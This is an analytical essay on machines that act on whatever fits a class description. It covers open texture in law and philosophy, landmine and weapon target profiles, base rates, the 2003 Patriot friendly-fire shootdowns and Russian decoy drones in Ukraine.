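# Goals set by class descriptions, and the instances nobody foresaw

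## Setting a goal by describing a class of things

People often give a machine its goal by describing a class of things to act on. A spam filter has to catch spam, a missile-defence battery has to shoot down incoming missiles, and a clean-up program has to delete files that nobody uses. The person who sets the goal does not list the items, usually because most of them have yet to turn up. The machine instead acts on whatever fits a description of the class, which may be some words, a rule, or a set of examples, and sooner or later it encounters something its makers did not foresee.

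A buried landmine is about the simplest machine of this kind. Richard Moyes's *Target Profiles* (2019), a discussion paper for the British non-profit Article 36, uses the pressure mine to explain how the others work. Someone lays the mine to hit enemy soldiers, and it explodes when something heavier than 10 kg presses on a plate resting on a spring. The mechanism responds only to weight, so a farmer or a cow will also set it off.

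The intended class is everything the person giving the instruction wants the system to act on, including things nobody has met yet. For the mine, that means enemy soldiers. The class description is the words, rule or examples that convey the intended class to the system. The mine's is "weight greater than 10 kg". The trigger set is everything the system would act on if it met it, which for the mine is anything that presses hard enough. Moyes uses the term "target profile" for the conditions under which a weapon applies force without a person checking. Most target profiles are patterns of sensor data, and the mine's is among the crudest.

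Moyes draws the intended class and the trigger set as two overlapping circles. The system gets the overlap right. The farmer and the cow are in the trigger set but outside the intended class, so they become false positives if they step on the plate. A soldier who crosses on a plank that spreads his weight is a false negative, because he is in the intended class but the system fails to act on him. Both circles contain things the system may never encounter, so a mine in an empty desert harms nobody even though its trigger set is enormous.

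An anti-vehicle mine in the same paper takes more than 150 kg to set off. Anything that heavy would also set off the 10 kg mine, so the anti-vehicle mine's trigger set is a subset of the 10 kg mine's. The higher threshold protects a farmer on foot, but a farmer on a tractor would still set off the mine. Moyes describes a general trade-off in which a narrow profile may miss intended targets whose signals do not match closely enough, while a crude one hits other things. No weight threshold can separate soldiers from farmers, because they weigh about the same. A different sensor might do much better. Moyes gives the example of a system that recognizes the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships, which few other objects would match.

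People accept the drawbacks of describing a class because the description lets a system act on things they have not found or examined themselves. An artillery crew fires at a place and a time that a person has chosen, and the gun needs no model of the target. A weapon that finds its own target can hit things whose location its user does not know, but somebody has to write down in advance what counts as a target. People accept the same trade-off with spam filters because they do not want to read every message to find the spam.

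The intended class and the trigger set can differ because the description leaves a case undecided, because the features it relies on pick out the wrong things, or because the world changes after the description is written.

### Cases that the description leaves undecided

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann thought that nearly all words for things in the world have what he called "open texture". Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts about the object settle whether the word applies. In Waismann's 1945 example, you see a cat next door, stroke it and hear it purr, but later it grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. The established use of "cat" doesn't settle whether the creature is a cat with extraordinary properties or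 a new species. Waismann also imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new sort of radiation.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people who need a sharper word can agree that a man is tall from 1.835 metres upward. No such agreement can remove open texture, because nobody knows what the next doubt will be about. In a passage quoted in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, Waismann attributed this to our inability to foresee all the circumstances in which a statement would be true or false. His examples are fanciful, but Shapiro and Roberts cite a real one from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. The word "mother" was clear until medicine made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and a third to bring it up.

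Many philosophers object that a word such as "gold" picks out a natural kind, and that science will eventually settle any odd case, as it did when atomic number replaced the spectrum as the test. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on whether natural kinds exist, but they point out that people classify for a purpose. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. That seems the right answer for the classes people give to machines, such as spam and unused files, which have no equivalent of atomic number to settle odd cases. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* faults Waismann for failing to separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. His example of the gigantic cat does invite that criticism, since we might just not know yet what the animal is. The difference matters in practice because further investigation can tell us more about the animal,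 but it can't settle a case that the word's meaning doesn't cover.

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the problem into law with a now-famous example, a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into the park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or nobody could communicate a rule. Around that core is a "penumbra" of debatable cases that share some features with the standard case and lack others. Things do not come already classified, so in the penumbra somebody has to decide whether the word applies and take responsibility for the decision.

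Hart thought that no drafter, however careful, could avoid this, and he explained why in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). People who make rules cannot know every combination of circumstances the future will bring. Hart calls this "relative ignorance of fact", and it produces a "relative indeterminacy of aim". Suppose a child brings an electric toy car to the park. The rule-makers had decided that peace and quiet was worth excluding cars, buses and motorcycles, but they had never weighed it against a child's pleasure in a toy car, so they had no aim on that question.

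This is a stronger claim than saying the words were poorly chosen. In Hart's example, the intended class is itself incomplete, so even a perfect record of what the rule-makers wanted would not settle whether the toy car belongs to it. It would be premature to call the car a false positive or a false negative until someone with the authority to decide has done so.

A court can deliberate about whether a toy car counts as a vehicle, but a land mine's spring either gives way or does not. The set of things that trigger a machine has no borderline cases, so the machine settles every case the description leaves open, usually without anybody noticing. Designers can reduce this problem by building in abstention, so that the machine declines to act or asks a person when membership in the class is in doubt. Without abstention, the machine behaves like the judges Hart criticized for fixing a rule's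 meaning once and for all, who settle future questions in advance "but also in the dark".

### Fuller's truck and the sleeping passenger

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958) challenges the idea of the core rather than the penumbra. It imagines local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Fuller thought that nobody could say whether the rule forbids this without asking what the rule was for. He thought we consult the purpose even for ordinary cars, but too quickly to notice. They look like easy cases only because a noisy car has to stay out whether the rule is meant to keep the park quiet or to protect pedestrians.

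He added a second example, a law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. The police bring two men before the judge. One is a passenger who was sitting upright and gently snoring at 3 a.m. while he waited for a delayed train. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but the officer arrested him before he fell asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who frees the passenger and fines the man with the blanket has been unfaithful to the law, and he clearly expected the answer no. If the law is aimed at people who use the station as a bedroom, the word "sleeps" wrongly includes the passenger, a false positive, and wrongly excludes the man with the blanket, a false negative.

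Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, argues that Fuller had a good point but explained it badly. The truck is a striking example only because a truck is a vehicle. Had the veterans wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have seen any conflict with the rule. So the word must have some meaning before anyone considers the rule's purpose; otherwise people could never understand a sentence they had not heard before. Schauer prefers the railway station example, because one can quibble about whether an immobilized truck is still a vehicle, but the passenger is clearly asleep. Tamanaha (2008), in *Revisting Hart v. Fuller*, a blog post, found what looked like a strong consensus among legal theorists on Hart's side of the debate.

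Schauer accepts that plain wording can conflict with good sense, and courts have had to deal with such conflicts. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), a statute made it an offence to obstruct the mail or its carriers, and an officer had arrested a mail carrier. The Supreme Court held that the statute did not apply to the officer.

The examples in the exchange pose different problems. Neither the wording of the rule nor its aim settles whether it covers the toy car. The wording clearly covers the snoring passenger, but that result is wrong. Fuller's remedy of looking to the purpose works well for the passenger, provided that whoever applies the rule knows the purpose and has permission to act on it. It helps less with the toy car, because the rule's purpose has not been fully worked out. It does not help with a mine, which is triggered by a spring and cannot take purposes into account.

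### Features that stand in for the class

Sleep in Fuller's station is a proxy feature, which is a measurable feature that stands in for membership of the intended class. Weight plays the same part in the mine. Hart described how such proxies arise by imagining a bad judge. The judge thinks of a standard car and picks out some of its features, say that people normally use it on land, that it can carry a person and that it propels itself. He then treats these three features as necessary and sufficient for being a vehicle. Applying the list without any thought about parks, he counts an electric toy car as a vehicle but excludes a bicycle, because it does not propel itself, and an aeroplane, because people do not normally use it on land.

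Designers of machines can only describe a target in terms of what the sensors measure. Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), in *Target profiles and labels*, a podcast episode from Article 36, describe two steps of translation. Designers turn a human concept into a pattern of data, and the machine then compares data from the world with that pattern. For a tank, the designers might choose the heat of the engine as measured by an infrared sensor, but civilian vehicles also have hot engines and could match the same pattern.

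Testing can reveal that a system responds to things outside its intended class only if the testers include such things. Moyes considers a weapon system that responds to the heat of vehicle engines in general. He argues that it would be wrong to test it on armoured vehicles alone and then tell a commander that it attacks only armoured vehicles. The system could pass that test perfectly because nothing in the test could have been a false positive.

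Examples raise a similar difficulty. Hart pictures a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The example doesn't settle whether the boy must use the same hand, do it slowly, or put the hat under the seat. The boy copes because he already has a fair idea of what adults think important. A machine that learns from examples also ends up relying on some features and ignoring others, but it has much less to guide it. In a trained agent, the result can be goal misgeneralization, where the agent competently pursues a goal in new situations that matched the intended one only in training. It may also be hard to discover afterwards which features the machine relied on. Moyes notes that the things that fool a machine-learned profile need not look anything like the target to a person.

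One natural response is to add exceptions, as in "attack anything with a hot engine unless it carries the emblem of an ambulance." This can help, but the exception needs its own profile, which can err in the same two ways. Moyes points out that many sorts of vehicle serve as ambulances and that their markings are easier to see in some conditions than in others. Hart had already made the same point about the rules lawyers use to interpret other rules, which are also written in general words and have to be interpreted.

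### Four kinds of unforeseen thing

A description that starts out adequate can also become inadequate. In the podcast, Moyes calls a target profile a "bundle of assumptions about the outside world", and those assumptions can stop being true. The longer a system runs, and the more varied the things it meets, the more likely it is to do something its makers did not intend. It may meet a novel instance, unlike anything the designers considered or the training data contained, or it may meet something entirely familiar. Suppose an army wants to hit enemy armoured vehicles with a weapon whose target profile is engine heat.

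Some unforeseen instances are simply new members of the intended class. For example, the enemy might introduce an armoured vehicle with an electric drive that runs cool. It belongs to the intended class just as the older models do, but it lies outside the trigger set, so the weapon ignores it. This can happen without anyone planning it, although an opponent who understands the profile may well alter his vehicles on purpose.

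New lookalikes cause the opposite error. If a manufacturer starts selling a large harvester whose engine gives off the same pattern of heat as a tank's, the weapon fires at it, even though nobody intended any deception.

People make decoys, such as a plywood tank with a heater in it, to fall inside the trigger set although they are outside the intended class. Decoys also cause false positives, but by design rather than at random. Lookalikes turn up at whatever rate farming and commerce supply them, and a long enough trial on ordinary roads will give some idea of that rate. Such a trial reveals very little about how the weapon will perform against decoys, because their makers look for whatever it handles worst and then produce that in quantity.

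Familiar things in a new mix are the easiest to overlook, because the system's makers knew about and tested each kind of thing it meets, and only the proportions have changed. Landmines in Syria seem to be an example. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (ABC News, 2026) reports figures from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Casualties in Syria rose by more than 50% in 2025, to 1,602, after civilians returned in large numbers following the fall of the Assad government. A co-author of the campaign's report attributed the rise to these returns. The devices had not become more sensitive. Worldwide, civilians made up about 84% of the 6,929 casualties the campaign recorded that year. These counts include unexploded ordnance as well as mines, so they do not give an error rate for the pressure mine, but they suggest how far the people who get hurt can differ from the people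 a mine-layer had in mind.

### The same profile in a different mix

To see the effect of the mix of vehicles, suppose a profile triggers on 90% of military vehicles and 5% of civilian ones, and an army uses it first near a front line and later in a busy town.

| | Near the front | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 200 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 100 | 1,000 |
| Triggers on military vehicles (90%) | 180 | 18 |
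| Triggers on civilian vehicles (5%) | 5 | 50 |
| Share of triggers that are intended | 180 of 185, or 97% | 18 of 68, or 26% |

The profile is the same in both columns, but the base rate, the share of intended members among all the things the system meets, falls from two thirds near the front to about 2% in the town. Moyes makes the same point without numbers, saying that for a weapon that strikes once, the chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are in the area.

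The profile is 18 times as likely to trigger on a military vehicle as on a civilian one (90 divided by 5), so a trigger multiplies the odds that the vehicle is military by 18, wherever the weapon is. Near the front, the odds start at 2 to 1 and become 36 to 1. In the town, they start at 1 to 50 and become 18 to 50, so the vehicle is still probably civilian. Wherever civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by more than 18 to 1, most of the vehicles this weapon hits will be civilian.

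If engineers raised the detection rate from 90% to 100%, 20 of the 70 triggers in the town would be intended, or 29%, which is hardly a change. To get the intended share back to 97% without improving detection, they would have to cut the rate of false triggers on civilian vehicles from 5% to 0.05%. When members of the intended class are rare, the share of triggers that are intended depends mostly on how often the system responds to things outside the class.

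Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the mix of things a system meets in training or testing and the mix it meets in use. The example is mild because it holds the 90% and the 5% fixed. In practice, the town would probably also have different civilian vehicles from those near the front, perhaps more delivery vans and buses, and if those run hotter than the cars in the original trial, the 5% will rise too. A commander who knows only that 97% of the weapon's triggers near the front were correct cannot predict how it will perform in the town. The commander needs the two separate rates, some reason to think they still hold there, and a rough count of the traffic.

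## A missile battery that classed a friendly aircraft as a missile, Kuwait 2003

Early in the Iraq war of 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both men on board. The Patriot system follows objects in the sky by radar, classes them by type and fires missiles at the dangerous ones. The battery's computer had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

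### The descent into Ali Al Salem

The aircraft, ZG710, was the second of a pair flying back to the Ali Al Salem air base. At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March in Kuwait (still 22 March in Britain), the pilot had just begun his descent and was at about 18,000 feet.

The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery queried the object by IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a system in which a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically answers a coded radio signal, but received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Their rules of engagement allowed them to shoot at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, and the board found that they had followed those rules.

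Other accounts give different times. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, puts the decision time at under ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the destruction of the aircraft. These figures may measure different intervals, but by any of them the crew had little time to work out that the computer was wrong.

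### Criteria that covered the whole world's missiles

Patriot's computer recognized hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types available worldwide, so they were very broad. They were meant to identify missiles attacking the battery, but the Tornado, a friendly jet coming in to land with a dead transponder, met them as soon as it began to descend.

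The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. An aircraft's flight path would then have been less likely to match them by accident. But tight criteria work only if the list of threats is right. If Iraq had secretly bought an unlisted missile, the computer might have failed to recognize the missile, which would have homed in on the radar. Broad criteria protect a crew against gaps in its side's intelligence, which is presumably why somebody chose them. The Cove favours matching the criteria to the known threat, but adds that people then have to keep monitoring the threat and refining the criteria.

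Suppose, using made-up numbers, that over a whole campaign the tighter criteria would save one aircraft with a crew of two, and that an unlisted missile, if one came, would kill ten people at a battery. Counting only lives, the tighter criteria are better as long as the chance of such a missile is below one in five. The chance is probably much lower than that against a country whose arsenal is familiar, but it may not be against an enemy who has been buying weapons from many suppliers.

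In this war, tighter criteria would probably have done very little harm. Hawley counts eleven engagements by US Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. None was against a real anti-radiation missile. One such missile did hit a Patriot battery, on 24 March, but it was American. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, the battery had locked its radar on a US F-16, and the pilot fired first, disabling the battery without injuring anyone. Nobody could have known on 22 March, however, how few anti-radiation missiles would come.

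The board's published findings do not show whether criteria fitted to Iraq's arsenal would have excluded the Tornado. They might not have if one of Iraq's own missiles descended at a similar speed and angle. The findings do suggest another way to tell an aircraft from a missile, which is to wait. If the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting rules out aircraft without excluding any type of missile, but it uses time that the crew will badly need if the missile is real.

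Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that no Iraqi aircraft were flying, so almost by definition anything in the air was American or British. He asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. But an order not to shoot at aircraft would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew believed they were shooting at a missile. Coyle also said that if Patriot couldn't tell the difference, it needed much more restrictive rules of engagement. The Air Force imposed such rules less than two weeks later, after a second aircraft was lost.

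The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation would be needed in heavy missile attacks. It was a poor match for a war with nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights. With so few missiles among so many flights, even a very low rate of misclassification could account for a large share of the launches. The board also judged that Patriot had dealt successfully with eight of the nine missiles and probably with the ninth, and none of them did any damage. That benefit can be set against the lost aircraft, but it came from the criteria for ballistic missiles, and the Tornado was misclassified under different criteria.

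### How much of the accident the criteria explain

The British inquiry named eight contributory factors but did not rank them. For some, it said what would probably have happened without them, which suggests how much each of those mattered.

| Factor | What went wrong | The inquiry's view of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world | Contributed to the accident |
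| The Tornado's transponder | It failed, most likely through a loss of power that the cockpit did not show | A reply to the encrypted query would have prevented both the classification and the launch |
| IFF codes | The battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft could answer | Made the accident more probable |
| Communications | The battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States | With a wider picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft |
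| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system | A delay would probably have led to reclassification |

The other three were the rules of engagement, the routing of aircraft, and misleading instructions about flying without IFF. The Tornado followed the published route, but its planners had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were. There was a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but ZG710's crew could not use it because they did not know about the failure. The navigator had checked the switches at the proper times, yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission.

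The inquiry made its firmest claim about the transponder. That claim fits with an explanation based on the classification criteria, because a missing reply was one of them. In effect, anything that flew like an anti-radiation missile counted as one unless it answered as a friend. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF system performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, so silence was a poor sign that an aircraft was hostile. A fair number of aircraft must have been silent, but Patriot crews shot at very few of them, because an aircraft also had to fly like a missile to be classed as one. According to The Cove, the other Tornado in the pair had a working transponder, and the battery did not shoot it down.

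The unloaded codes may have mattered less than their place on the list suggests, because if the transponder had lost all power, it could not have answered the unencrypted query either.

The criteria and the missing reply together explain the symbol on the screen, but the computer did not launch the missile by itself. The crew were supposed to catch its mistakes, and the Army had not equipped or trained them well for this. They could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Their training had covered generic threats, but not the threats specific to Iraq or how to recognize a false alarm. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the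 air.

Hawley found that the Army also had warning from a series of operational tests in which Patriot misclassified objects. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and nobody added it to the training. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the computer's known errors but never tested whether they could. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. That seems right for the Tornado. A crew who could recognize a false alarm would have made the battery's trigger set smaller than the computer's, but this crew had learned to trust the symbol, so the battery's set was nearly the same as the computer's.

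The criteria are therefore a necessary part of the explanation, but probably not the largest. Better training or working communications might have saved the Tornado even with the same criteria.

The American and British governments stressed different causes in the conclusions they published on 14 May 2004. US Central Command, as reported in American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), said that the failed transponder had resulted in the misidentification, and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. In Parliament, the British defence minister Caplin (2004) said that there was no single cause, and listed the wide classification criteria and the rules of engagement alongside the transponder. The two accounts agree on the facts, but transponders sometimes fail, and the American statement does not explain that the criteria made such a failure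 so dangerous. The US Army's own board was harsher about training than Central Command. Hawley quotes its view that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

### The F/A-18 over Karbala

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot batteries keep their launchers on standby to give people a second look at a target. Hawley explains that the computer could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until somebody switched a launcher to ready.

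On 2 April a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command found a classification error, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. The matching reports increased confidence in the classification, and the centre ordered the launch. Agreement between two batteries is weak evidence if both can make the same mistake for the same reason. The investigators' public summary did not explain how the operators had mistaken an aircraft for a much faster missile.

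In Hawley's 2017 account, by contrast, electromagnetic interference between radars had produced a false track, and there was no object there. An officer at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor then searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, the jet never matched the description of a missile, and tighter criteria would have helped only if they excluded false tracks caused by interference. The precaution that commanders had added after the Tornado also failed, because the officer did not know, or did not remember, what his order would do.

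The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence, which made the trigger set about as narrow as it could be. Hawley thought this took Patriot "out of the fight", since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. No more ballistic missiles came after the change.

The Army later changed its training to include incidents like those of 2003 and to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not go as planned and operators faced situations they had not seen before.

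### Shootdowns since 2024

On 22 December 2024 the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 that was about to land on the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea, and narrowly missed a second. Both aircrews survived. The Navy's investigation found that the ship had misidentified the jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified it as an anti-ship cruise missile, like those that Yemen's Houthi rebels had fired at the group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group as contributing causes.

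This resembles the Tornado case in some ways. IFF failed again, this time because of a fault in the ship's equipment that the people on watch did not know about. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group it was defending. But the investigators judged that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, whereas the Patriot crew had followed their rules. Neither account attributes the error to criteria that were too broad. The Navy found the same IFF problem on other ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting the combat system.

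Much less is known about the three US F-15Es lost over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack. Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed press reports, based on unnamed sources, that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. If so, a ground system's criteria may have had nothing to do with the losses. In June, Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026) reported an Iranian state television interview in which pilots said that their intrusion had caused the confusion. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* (2026)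 said that the public still had no full explanation of the misidentification.

The latest case is an F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. The pilot ejected and is in good condition. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports Central Command's preliminary assessment that another US aircraft incorrectly targeted the F-16. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has since announced it will use "Incorrect Targeting" in place of "friendly fire". The new term could cover a misclassified track, a misunderstood order or a missile that hits the wrong aircraft, and investigators have not yet established what happened to the F-16.

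## Decoys and painted trucks in the war in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, Russia tries to cause misidentification deliberately, whereas the Tornado over Kuwait was not designed to resemble a missile. Russia builds cheap drones that air defences will mistake for dangerous ones, and since about May 2026 it has painted trucks to keep Ukrainian drones from recognizing them. The decoys add false positives to Ukraine's trigger set, and the paint, if it works, removes real targets from it.

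### Foam and wood with the echo of a Shahed

Russia's main long-range attack drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that flies to its target and explodes there. According to an Associated Press investigation summarized in Ukrinform's *AP: Russians start using thermobaric drones alongside decoys*, Russia drew up a plan in late 2022, called Operation False Target, to send dozens of unarmed decoys, some stuffed with rags or foam, along with the armed drones. The two main types of decoy today are the Gerbera, made of foam, and the Parodiya, made of wood.

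The Parodiya, a small decoy drone, carries a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses incoming radar waves onto a reflector and sends them back the way they came. This strengthens the drone's echo, so on radar it looks like a much larger Shahed, according to Ukrainian News. Maurin (2026), who served in a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine, writes in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that the echoes are similar enough for air defenders to treat both types as a threat.

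Ukraine wants to shoot down drones that carry explosives, but radar cannot detect a warhead. It measures features such as position, speed and echo strength, which have to serve as proxies. A decoy therefore needs to copy only the features that the other side measures and can leave out the rest, including the warhead.

Decoys make up a little over a third of the drones that Russia launches. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) gives 5,131 launches for that month, 3,065 of them armed, which leaves about 40% as decoys. For April 2026, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, gives 6,583 launches and a decoy share of 35%. The Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, put the share at about 40% in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. These figures probably all come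 from Ukrainian military counts, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate.

The decoys do seem to draw fire. In one week of late November 2026, Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet-powered Shaheds and neutralized 91% of its other drones, according to General Staff figures in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). If 40 of every 100 of those other drones were decoys, Ukraine must have neutralized at least 31 of the decoys, even assuming it stopped all 60 armed drones. "Neutralized" may include jamming, which uses up no interceptor, so we can't tell from the figure how many shots Ukraine fired at decoys. Ukrainian News, relaying Air Force data, says the decoys work much less well than Moscow could have hoped, though Ukraine would have reason to say that even if they worked well. Ukraine has also built its own long-range decoy, the Spectr,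 to wear down Russian air defences.

### The price of shooting at decoys

Suppose 40 of the 100 drones in a Russian attack are decoys. Maurin puts the cost of a decoy at no more than $10,000, so Russia has spent at most $400,000 on them. Maurin puts the cost of a Western surface-to-air interceptor at several hundred thousand to several million dollars, and that of the Sting, a small Ukrainian drone that hunts other drones, at $2,500. Firing one interceptor at each decoy would cost Ukraine $20 million with $500,000 missiles, or $100,000 with Stings.

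Ukraine spends at least $50 on missiles for every dollar Russia spent on the decoys, but could spend as little as 25 cents if it used Stings. The 25-cent figure is a little optimistic, because Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* prices a Gerbera at only $2,000 to $3,000. At that price, 40 decoys cost $80,000 to $120,000, and Ukraine would spend about as much on Stings as Russia spent on the decoys.

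These ratios matter for who runs out of money first, but they don't tell an air-defence crew whether to fire at a particular drone. That depends on what the drone might destroy. The crew should engage when

p × D > C

where p is the probability that the drone is armed, D is the damage to expect if an armed one gets through, and C is the cost of the interceptor.

If decoys and Shaheds look exactly alike on radar, the probability p that a drone is armed is the base rate, 60% in this example, for every drone. The crew has no reason to treat any two drones heading for the same target differently. If a second sensor, perhaps a camera, correctly labels 90% of the decoys but also labels 10% of the armed drones as decoys, then out of 100 drones it would put the decoy label on 36 decoys and 6 armed drones. One in seven of the drones with that label would be armed.

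| | $500,000 missile | $2,500 Sting |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of engaging the 40 decoys | $20 million | $100,000 |
| Cost of engaging all 100 drones | $50 million | $250,000 |
| Damage that justifies a shot when 60% are armed | over $833,000 | over $4,200 |
| Damage that justifies a shot at a drone labelled as a decoy | over $3.5 million | over $17,500 |

The label changes many decisions about firing a missile but hardly matters for a Sting, because almost anything worth defending is worth more than $17,500. Perfect sorting would save Ukraine $20 million per hundred drones if it used missiles and $100,000 if it used Stings. A cheap interceptor can therefore partly substitute for a good classifier. It makes a broad trigger set affordable, at least where the false positives are foam drones rather than crewed aircraft, as in Kuwait.

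The rule as stated holds only if every interceptor hits. If half of them miss, the damage needed to justify a shot doubles. The rule also treats C as a price, which is wrong when interceptors are scarce. If a battery has four interceptors left and a ballistic missile is on the way, C should be the damage that an interceptor fired at a Gerbera would have prevented later.

Ukraine did deploy cheap interceptors at scale. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that they had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May 2026. Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, launching around 350 in June and 1,500 in July. In October it launched more than 4,000, along with 4,740 propeller-driven ones, according to *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026). The jets reach 600 km/h, and in October Ukraine still had to refine and mass-produce its new interceptors against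 them. Until it has enough, it also has to use aircraft and other air-defence weapons, and many of those shots presumably cost far more than a Sting.

### Learning to recognize a known decoy

Maurin expects a fake signature to work best when it is new. He argues that a system trained on confirmed examples will later label it as a fake, although he adds that neither outcome is automatic. Russia began using Gerberas actively in 2024, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media (2026), and their wreckage has since given Ukraine plenty of examples to learn from. Yet Frontliner reports that Russia planned to build about 50,000 decoys in 2026, alongside some 60,000 attack drones, which suggests that Russia thinks decoys still work.

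One likely reason is that retraining can only teach a classifier to use differences that the sensor records. If the lens makes the two echoes the same, training on ten thousand more echoes will not help the classifier tell them apart. Ukraine would need another kind of measurement, such as a close-up picture. But by the time an interceptor's camera is near enough to take one, Ukraine has already incurred most of the cost of responding to the decoy.

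Recognizing a Gerbera is also less useful than it was, because some are now armed. By June 2026 LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, was describing the drone as mainly a decoy but able to scout and to carry a warhead of up to 2.5 kg. In February Ukrainians had found one with a mounting for a smaller attack drone. In November Ukraine's military intelligence agency described an enlarged version, the Gerbera-2, with a 25 kg warhead and a range of 1,200 km. Russia may have just wanted a cheaper attack drone, but "ignore Gerberas" is no longer a safe instruction. If an armed one would do $50,000 of damage, a $2,500 shot at any Gerbera is worth taking once more than one in twenty is armed, so Russia needs to arm only a few to make Ukraine shoot at them all.

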